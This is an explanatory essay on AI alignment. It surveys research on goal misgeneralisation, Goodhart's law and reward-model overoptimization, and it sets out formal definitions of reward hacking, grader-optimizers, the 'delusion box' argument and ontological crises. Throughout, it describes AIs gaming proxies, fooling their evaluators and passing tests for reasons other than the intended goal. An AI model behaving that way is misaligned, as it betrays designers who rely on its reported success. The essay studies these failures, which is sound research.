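Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to teach an agent a proxy that is easier to learn than the intended goal, or that comes up more often. In one of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When later placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. An AI that learned to make diamond where carbon was scarce might similarly end up hoarding carbon.

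A good record can even be evidence that an AI is pursuing a proxy rather than the true goal. Langosco and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and others that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward when its designers train it on a proxy instead.

It is hard to guess in advance which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, and then observed which of two objects each agent reached first, for 276 pairs. Here, shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did.

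The agents' choices outside their training were mostly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. These predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs of objects they had held back. An agent can therefore have fairly consistent preferences that did not show in its training record.

Those preferences also depended on the order of training. Some agents learned to reach one object and later learned to reach another, and they kept some preference for the first object's colour and shape even when the second object shared neither. Two AIs with the same recent record might therefore have different preferences because of something they learned much earlier.

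This is also a reason for some optimism, because training history, like behaviour, is evidence about goals. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences using only its training history. After fitting it to agents with one stage of training, they could predict the preferences of agents with two stages. The model has 57 adjustable numbers in total for 298 agents. However, all the agents had the same kind of network and were limited to toy mazes, and the researchers trained each one with only one random seed.

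Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish pursuing a wrong goal from losing skill. In a grid world, a board of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time, they compared how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some square with how probable it would be if it were following a rule without any goal. They calculated a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal for an agent that went straight to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for one that moved randomly when it started in an unfamiliar place. The method requires a list of every goal the agent might have. That list is easy to write for a small board, where each square is a possible goal, but not for an AI that might have any goal.

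The coin experiment is now a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain how an AI can learn the wrong goal. More recent work tries to prevent this failure. The regret-based training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested depends on levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy. They define a level as non-separating if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training on non-separating levels never penalizes an agent that pursues the proxy as well as it can. In further experiments, the method could succeed even when the original mix contained no separating levels, provided that the adversary's edits could create them. Designers therefore need a way to reach situations in which the proxy would fail, even though they do not need to know the proxy in advance.

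### Sapphires, chairs and shiny things

Turner's proposal in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* includes separating tests of this kind. The trainers reward the AI for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, or a small object that isn't a diamond. Suppose that the sapphire is small and blue, the white shiny object is a large polished tile, and the small object is a dull pebble. AIs with different goals would then approach different things:

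| Goal | Diamond | Sapphire | Chairs | Tile | Pebble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gems | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Shiny objects | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Small objects | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Colourless gems | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Diamonds | yes | no | no | no | no |

All six goals fit the test with the diamond alone. Adding the sapphire eliminates four of them, and the chairs, tile and pebble then eliminate neither of the remaining two. The value of a test therefore depends on which goals remain, and a thousand more chairs would not help eliminate either one. A colourless sapphire would eliminate the goal of approaching colourless gems, but the trainers would have to think of that test or have a method that finds it.

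Contrast tests can also introduce new proxies. Turner mentions a suggestion to put a "diamond" label beneath the diamond so that the AI's internal representation of diamond becomes more active. If only diamonds have labels, an AI that approaches labels will pass every test. To rule this out, the trainers would need to put the same label under some of the chairs.

Even a perfect set of contrasts between objects would not show what the AI wants to do with diamonds. Turner expects his AI to acquire separate interests in acquiring diamonds, being near them, seeing them and producing them. Approaching a diamond and ignoring a sapphire is consistent with all four. The difference matters for maximization because an AI that only wants to be near a diamond has little reason to make a second one.

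Turner also describes a contrast test for quantity, in which the trainers offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and an even chance of five or none, and reward it for taking the gamble. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so taking it is evidence that the AI is not satisfied with two. But an AI that likes gambling would also take it, so the trainers would need to offer other choices in which the gamble is worse. Turner claims only that such training makes the AI more like a maximizer in situations that it represents in similar ways.

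Turner wants to run the object contrasts early, before the AI knows it is in training or can plan over many steps. He argues that at that stage the AI cannot approach diamonds merely to earn reward and protect some other goal from change, so its choices reflect its real tendencies. This seems plausible for a simple enough AI. By the same reasoning, the same record from a more capable AI is weaker evidence, because an AI that understands the tests can pass them for reasons unrelated to diamond.

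### Looking inside the AI

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result covers strategies that depend only on behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only the policy. Designers who can inspect the AI's internal workings have more information than either theorem assumes. Suppose they found that an AI predicts the results of its possible actions, estimates how much diamond each would produce, and takes the action with the highest estimate. They would have good evidence that it is neither following its policy by rote nor trying to destroy diamond and failing.

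Researchers can already do something like this for simple agents. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose entire policy is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can read. The agent learned to reach a goal in the top right corner of a grid while avoiding lava that never moved. Before testing it on other layouts, the researchers could see from the tree that it had learned to solve only that one. When they moved the goal and lava, the agent got stuck, which confirmed this. The failure is closer to a loss of skill than to the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal, but the researchers did find it by reading the tree. Larger networks are much harder to read. Even Brown and Young's maze agents have 4.8 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

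Turner proposes combining inspection with contrast tests. The designers would find which internal features a diamond activates, then adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature correctly distinguishes the cases where the AI should approach from those where it should not. If the AI still chose correctly, its decisions would probably depend on that feature. This is more efficient than guessing at proxies one by one because the designers can see which features still need separating. However, they must identify every relevant feature, and a combination of several features might separate the cases as well as the one they have labelled "diamond".

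Inspecting the wrong part of an AI can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had two components, a critic that estimated future reward and an actor that chose the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall at the end. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

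## What happens to a proxy when it is optimized harder

Suppose tests and inspections show that an AI pursues something that closely tracks diamond wherever the designers have looked, such as a learned estimate of how much diamond each plan will produce. A more capable AI can search through more plans, and up to a point it will usually make more diamond. But a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once it is optimized hard enough, which researchers call Goodhart's law.

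Optimizing a proxy harder may bring diminishing gains in the target, no gain, or harm, depending on the proxy's errors. Small calculations show how each can happen.

### Picking the best of many estimates

Let V be a plan's true value, which is how much better or worse than average it is at producing diamond, and let X be the error in the AI's estimate of V. The proxy is U = V + X, and the AI picks the plan with the highest U. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

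From 1,000 plans, the winner scores about 4.6 on average, but its true value is only about 2.3. A plan gets a high score partly by being good and partly by being overrated, and here the two contribute equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general rule, which for normal distributions with mean zero is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

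The left side is the expected true value of a plan that scores u, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, only a tenth of a plan's score would be true value on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would then score about 10.3 and have a true value of about 1.0.

With both standard deviations at 1, the averages for different amounts of search are:

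| Plans considered | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Highest true value among the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true value is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. The gap grows from 0.8 to 3.4 as the number of plans increases, but more search always produces more diamond here. The AI gets about 71% of the best available gain over an average plan, whether it considers five plans or a million. This is well short of the maximum, but nobody who saw only the proxy could do better, because the plan with the highest score also has the highest expected value.

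An AI that knows how large its errors tend to be can correct for the curse by halving every score. This makes its expectations accurate, but it still picks the same plan. If it underestimates its errors for a few unusual plans, a wide search will tend to find those plans, and the correction will be too small for them.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but not under every distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, if X is the error, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

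Suppose a plan scores 10, and its score is the sum of its true value V and an error X. If V and X are independent standard normal variables, an even split between them is about 72 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 10, because one extreme value is much rarer than two moderate ones. If V stays normal but the probability density of large errors is proportional to 1/x⁴, a true value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. A very high score is then evidence of a very large error and almost no evidence of a high true value.

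Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in such cases

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

If the AI accepts only plans that score above a high enough threshold, the plan it gets is worth no more on average than one picked at random. As the threshold increases, average true value first rises and later falls back. The theorem requires V and X to be independent, V to have a finite mean and a much thinner tail than X, and X to meet a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a satisficer could also work by picking any plan above a threshold, in which case it would have the same problem as an agent that looks for the highest score.

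They also prove that if X is independent of V and has a thin enough tail, and V has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. So two proxies could match the target equally well in everyday use, yet under extreme optimization one could become very useful and the other worthless.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Independent random errors in a proxy can make optimizing it useless, but in these models they never push the result below average. Optimizing a proxy that omits something the designers need can make the result worse than average.

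Suppose a factory divides its capacity between making stones and checking that they are diamond. Let d be the quantity of stones and h the quality control, with d + h at most 1. The true utility is ln(d) + ln(h), but the proxy counts only d. Since ln(d) + ln(h) = ln(d × h), the true utility ranks outcomes by d × h, which can be at most 0.25. If h is the share of stones that are genuine, d × h is the output of genuine diamond.

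| Quantity d (the proxy) | Quality control h | True utility | d × h, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −4.61 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.41 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 | 100% |

The factory starts with most of its capacity idle. An agent that maximizes the proxy d first uses this idle capacity, which raises d to 0.9 without reducing quality control, so true utility rises too. After that, the agent can make more stones only by cutting quality control. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 adds a tenth to the number of stones but removes nine tenths of the quality control, which leaves true utility slightly lower than at the start. Someone who watched only the early stage would have seen the proxy and true utility rise together.

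Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and the robot's proxy depends on fewer than L of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and having more of any attribute uses up some of the constraint. The robot pushes its proxy as high as it can go. They prove that true utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold:

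- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall low enough.

The proof starts with the set of possible states whose true utility is at least some chosen level, and with the state in that set where the proxy is highest. From that state, the robot can slightly reduce an omitted attribute and use what this frees up to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy is then higher than in any state in the set, so the new state must lie outside it and have true utility below the chosen level. A robot that keeps raising its proxy must therefore eventually leave the set.

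The factory meets both conditions if we treat ln(d) and ln(h) as the attributes. Changing either condition removes the disaster. If a rule kept h at 0.1 or above, the agent would stop at d = 0.9 and h = 0.1, which is much better than where it began. If the true utility were simply d + h, cutting quality control to make stones would not lower utility, and maximizing d would be fine. The theorem is therefore about goods that cannot replace one another. That seems to describe much of what people want, and also diamond production if the AI's idea of diamond leaves out something essential.

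Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, as the rule about h does, so every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is much harder than holding h constant. In the second, the people keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the people to react, and does not stop them from replacing the proxy. In the factory, the people would tell the agent to improve quality control once d reached 0.5.

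A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses agents that get a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. Suppose an AI earns 100 points for each large diamond and needs about 50 days to collect the carbon for one, so making diamonds earns it about 2 points a day. If the designers also award 5 points, as encouragement, for each day that the carbon store is full, the AI earns more by filling the store once and never using it. The bonus might still work as intended for an AI too unskilled to notice this alternative.

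In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more sweeping result about objectives that depend only on outcomes. They measure how many bits of information about the designers' preferences the proxy contains. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two outcomes. In the better one, a robot with an untrained network for a brain falls over and does no harm. In the worse one, a superintelligent robot maximizes a randomly chosen reward function and rearranges the world into something that probably has no place for people. They argue that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophe unless its proxy contains an impractically large amount of information, while an agent whose capabilities are suitably limited produces something valuable.

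They say their results apply to any objective that a modern AI company's methods produce. But the agent they model knows its environment and picks whichever policy maximizes a fixed proxy, so the results apply to a trained AI only to the extent that the AI does the same.

### Experiments with reward models

Developers of language models routinely use a proxy of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

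In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when that optimization goes too far, using models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They treated its scores as the truth and called them gold scores. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, held back a tenth, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it.

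They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the distribution of answers from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

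Here Q(x) is the original probability of answer x, P(x) is the new probability, and the sum runs over all answers. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

As the optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. With r as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

Best-of-n: gold score = r(α − βr)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = r(α − β ln r)

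The score starts at zero. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α gives the early benefit and β determines how soon it turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the score peaks at r = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

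Larger proxies held up better, with β falling smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. This is weak reassurance about larger models, since Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

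Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors true value would always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may give high scores to absurdly long ones. The same curve appears when developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula had half the typical prediction error of a simple quadratic curve in that setting. Those tests used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true value.

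Developers often penalize KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the language model where the proxy is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that it may not protect against heavy-tailed errors at all. Suppose the language model originally has a one in 10²¹ chance of writing an answer that scores over 10 million. Raising that chance to one in a million adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. The penalty is therefore negligible, and the model almost always answers as it did before.

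Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their scores had heavy tails. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, both for random text and for answers written by another language model. They also searched for text with extremely high scores. If 1% of outputs had been the highest-scoring text they found, the average score would have risen by less than 0.03, with a large increase in divergence. They could not search every possible text, so they can't rule out heavy tails.

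If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, optimization should have kept helping. It did not in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. They give an example of how an unbiased proxy without heavy-tailed errors can stop being useful. True value, V, is standard normal, and the proxy is exactly right except for plans with V between −1 and 1. Those mediocre plans have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and variance 4. A plan that scores 10 is almost certainly a mediocre plan with a large error, because a plan really worth 10 is far rarer. However high the AI sets its threshold, the expected true value does not rise past about 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it appears to be 1, because the better mediocre plans need a smaller error to pass.

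The most recent measurements concern how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the expected gain in true reward can be no more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The reason for the second limit is that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and a policy has no information about the rest. The best of N normal draws grows only as the square root of log N, as in the table of plans above. Once log M is the smaller quantity, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, from a thousand to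 a trillion.

Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model in place of people. It had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the comparisons contained no random mistakes, the square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score reached. For the smallest proxy, log M alone fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

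In their proof, the proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, so its scores already correct for the optimizer's curse. Optimizing such a proxy harder eventually stops helping but does not hurt on average, so their theory does not predict the falls in gold score seen in practice. Those falls come from proxies that are confidently wrong about answers far from their training data.

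### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A strict definition of safety would require that improving the proxy can never make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the expected return under one reward and J₂ under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent can move to any policy with a higher proxy return without losing true return.

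Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, switching to a different set of rooms never raises the proxy score while lowering the true reward.

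That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The first has a higher proxy return (0.6 versus 0.5) but a lower true return (0.6 versus 1.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomized policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same return. This result still holds when only policies that score well on the proxy are considered. For any finite set of policies, though, they prove that some less trivial unhackable pair of rewards exists.

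Almost every useful proxy fails this test, so failing it is weak evidence of danger. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest looking for proxies that are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimization. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. This definition applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the AI's behaviour before optimization. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

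Whether the factory's proxy is hackable depends on the definition. With h kept at 0.1 or above, maximizing d raises the factory's utility from −4.61 to −2.41, which satisfies the looser definition by improving on the starting point. Under the strict definition, the proxy is still hackable, because d is higher at (0.9, 0.1) than at (0.5, 0.5) but true utility is lower. The factory would also make only 36% of the genuine diamond it could. A proxy that is safe enough for getting more of a target can therefore still be useless for maximizing it.

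### Turner's objection

Nearly all these results describe a search for whatever scores highest on a fixed evaluation. Turner argues that a well-designed AI would not work that way. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he distinguishes an agent that cares about diamonds from one that cares about evaluations of how many diamonds a plan will produce. The second agent values diamonds only as a means to a high evaluation. Turner compares designing such an agent to creating a sociopath who cares only about making toasters and arranging the world so that he can make them only by making diamonds.

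Turner's main example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, or about working hard itself. If he cares about her evaluation, he has a reason to look for anything that would fool her, so her judgment has to be right about every plan he could think of. Turner is 95% confident that any such evaluation of a real-world task gives some inputs high scores for irrelevant reasons, because there are so many possible plans. If the son cares about working hard, he still judges his plans and sometimes misjudges them, but he gains nothing by his own standards from a plan that only looks like hard work.

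Turner does not object to evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds the most fun is evaluating plans in order to have fun. If the person's only aim were to find the plan with the highest fun rating, a drug that corrupted the rating would be as good as a party. Turner calls an agent with that aim a grader-optimizer.

He accepts that an agent that values diamonds is subject to the optimizer's curse, but argues that the curse comes in degrees. The agent considers only a few, mostly ordinary plans at a time, so its errors should be modest. In the table of plans above, the best of five overstates its value by 0.8, compared with 3.4 for the best of a million. More importantly, a reflective agent can choose what to think about next. If it simulated a malign superintelligence in detail and asked for advice, the simulation might persuade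 it that a worthless plan would make endless diamonds. A grader-optimizer would favor that outcome because the plan would receive an enormous evaluation. An agent that values diamonds would not start the simulation, because it would predict that doing so leads to few real diamonds.

On this view, values guide the search rather than being exploited by it, so Turner concludes that they don't have to be perfect. A person's liking for candy consists of thousands of small influences on decisions, and someone who lost a few of them would still like candy. By contrast, a single plan with an absurdly high score can ruin a grader-optimizer.

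Nobody has found an evaluation that is safe to maximize, whether the goal is human values, diamonds, or even putting a strawberry on a plate. Since the difficulty does not seem to depend on how complicated the goal is, Turner suspects it comes from requiring an evaluation that nobody can exploit. The maximizer in Yudkowsky's problem is simplified so that it cannot reflect. Turner thinks this may have made the problem unsolvable, because reflection protects real agents from fooling themselves.

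### The replies

One commenter replied that strong selection is unavoidable, because any AI capable enough to be useful will act on plans that some process has selected very strongly. The question is what that process selects for. If training goes slightly wrong, the mother may get a son who values challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, without ever trying to fool anyone. Considering only two or three plans is not in itself a safeguard, since some process must have picked them out of all the possible plans.

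Turner answered that his argument does not require perfect values, because weakening one of the many influences that make up an interest in diamonds would not lead the AI to create a universe without diamonds. The commenter agreed, but worried instead that the designers might accidentally reward the AI for producing pictures of diamonds or pretty transparent rocks. The AI would then form values around those things and use all its intelligence to pursue pictures or clear quartz.

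Another commenter similarly argued that the programmer and the AI each have their own understanding of what diamonds are, and that the AI pursues diamonds as it understands them. If the two understandings differ, the programmer will see the AI exploiting a loophole, while the AI will see an excellent way to make diamonds. The conflict that was between the AI and an evaluator is now between the AI and the programmer.

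A third participant defended Turner by separating how an AI thinks from how designers get it to think that way. Both designs can go wrong in training, but only the grader-optimizer also tries to fool its own evaluator. The first commenter doubted that two problems must be worse than one, because that depends on how large they are. An AI that maximizes a careful person's evaluations might go less wrong than one with badly instilled values.

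Turner seems right that an agent can use an evaluation without wanting a high score, and that the theorems do not automatically apply to such an agent. But true value can fall even when nothing in the system wants a high score. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the language model wrote its answers exactly as before, a simple program picked the one with the highest proxy score, and the gold score still fell. The fall depends on how strongly the whole process selects for the proxy. Turner's reflective agent is safer mainly because it selects less strongly where it expects its own judgment to fail.

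It can do this only for errors that it recognizes as errors. The first commenter imagined an AI that values diamonds and discovers a cheaper manufacturing process that adds some impurities. Because a tiny saving would be worth a great deal across many factories, the AI thinks hard about how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. In searching for efficiency, it also searches for places where its concept of diamond is too broad. If the concept leaves out purity, the AI has nothing to reflect on, and it will cut quality control as readily as the agent in the factory.

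Turner's agent may also give up some diamond for safety, because a few of the plans it declines to think through might really produce far more than the rest. Turner can accept that loss, since he wants lots of diamonds, not the most possible. Another participant suggested that the loss might be small, because an agent may get better results by its own standards by not trying to rank every possible plan. But someone who wants 99% of the possible diamond in every condition needs a search wide enough to find nearly the best plan, and a concept of diamond accurate enough to remain reliable under that search.

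## Specifying diamond when the AI's picture of physics changes

Even without a wide search, a concept of diamond can stop working if the AI's understanding of physics changes after the designers specify it. An agent's ontology is the kinds of things in its model of the world, such as atoms or quantum fields. If a utility function counts atoms and the AI concludes that the world is made of something else, it is unclear what the function should count. Arbital distinguishes two difficulties: the designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to find diamond in the AI's model.

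### Why AIXI pursues its inputs

For AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward maximizer, each hypothesis about the world is a computer program that takes AIXI's actions and outputs the observations and rewards to expect. AIXI discards every program that disagrees with what it has observed so far, and then scores each plan:

score(plan) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, plan)

The sum runs over the remaining programs q, where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits and R(q, plan) is the total reward that q predicts if AIXI follows the plan. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count most. No computer can calculate this sum exactly, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, but the problem of specifying diamond would remain even if one could.

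The designers know what a program's output means, because it has the same format as the signals from AIXI's webcam, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. A program that predicts the webcam well might contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding those atoms in an arbitrary program. Arbital describes an extreme case in which the program simulates a universe where a superintelligent civilization evolves and tries to guess the webcam's next signal. To count the diamonds in our world, the designers would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts, and hope that it had already worked out the number.

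That leaves the designers with rewards for what reaches AIXI's inputs, such as pictures of diamonds. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out an argument by Ring and Orseau about where this leads. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and the agent can average r without the box. If it assigns probability P to the box's existence, trying to use the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), where the last term allows for full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore prefers the box whenever

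P > 1 / (2 − r)

If making real diamonds would earn 0.9, the agent switches to fake pictures once it is about 91% sure that the box exists. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, but this one is hard to fault for an agent that values only its inputs.

### AIXI-atomic

Arbital's atom-counting agent, which takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond across its models of the universe, avoids this difficulty because its hypotheses are readable. Suppose programmers who know about atoms, but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics, build such an agent, called AIXI-atomic:

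1. They let it consider only universes made of classical atoms. They adjust the laws of these universes, clumsily if necessary, to reproduce every phenomenon known at the time.
2. Every hypothesis represents a carbon atom by the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.
3. A fixed rule translates simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into the signals that AIXI-atomic should expect.

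This could work well at first. As long as classical atoms can explain everything the agent sees, its leading hypotheses have a 6 wherever the world has a carbon atom, and it can raise the count only by making diamond.

Then the AI sees the results of quantum experiments. A universe of classical atoms doesn't naturally produce such results, but it can contain an enormous computer, built from those atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. This hypothesis may start with a tiny probability. But the programmers have ruled out every quantum universe, so it only has to be simpler than the other atomic explanations that fit the data, and Arbital expects that it will be.

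AIXI-atomic would then believe that everything it has seen, including all the diamond it has made, is a calculation inside that computer. Its utility function ignores simulated carbon and counts only the atoms of the universe that contains the computer. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in that outer universe, through whatever effect its actions might have on the computer or its surroundings. Any diamond it went on making in our universe would be a side effect. Arbital says it is not obvious how the agent would behave.

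The agent behaves exactly like one that believes in quantum universes but finds them all equally good. Let p be the probability that the universe is atomic, and let c be the constant utility of every quantum universe. Then

expected utility = (1 − p) × c + p × (expected count if the universe is atomic)

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the choice, however small p is. This agent would choose the slightest chance of one more diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms over turning a planet into real diamond.

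The agent's past success would not have revealed the problem, because defining diamond in terms of "carbon atoms" or "indivisible carbon atoms" leads to the same actions until the quantum data arrive. Reading the utility function would not have helped much either, since the programmers would have found that it counted carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, as they intended. To foresee the failure, they would have had to ask what the agent would do if their own physics were wrong.

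Today's programmers know about quantum mechanics, so they would not make this particular mistake. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. A realistic AI would run into the problem long before it discovered new physics. It could not model the world atom by atom, so it would represent an aircraft's wing as a single object when studying lift and as atoms when studying corrosion. If it found a more efficient way to represent crystals, a utility function tied to the old representation could no longer identify diamond.

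### Translating the goal into a new model

A sensible agent that learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already proposed one for a narrow class of models, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. The agent's actions change the state, and the state determines, perhaps with some randomness, what the agent's sensors detect.

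De Blanc's method looks for a map, φ, from the states of the new model to those of the old one. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′)

Here φ(s′ | s) is the probability that the map assigns to old state s′ when the new state is s. To choose φ, a program also searches for a map in the other direction. It adjusts both maps so that translating a state from either model into the other, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back gives an answer as close as possible to the right one. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

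In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The first two rows below show the results from the best map found in ten runs of the program. The last row shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

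| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

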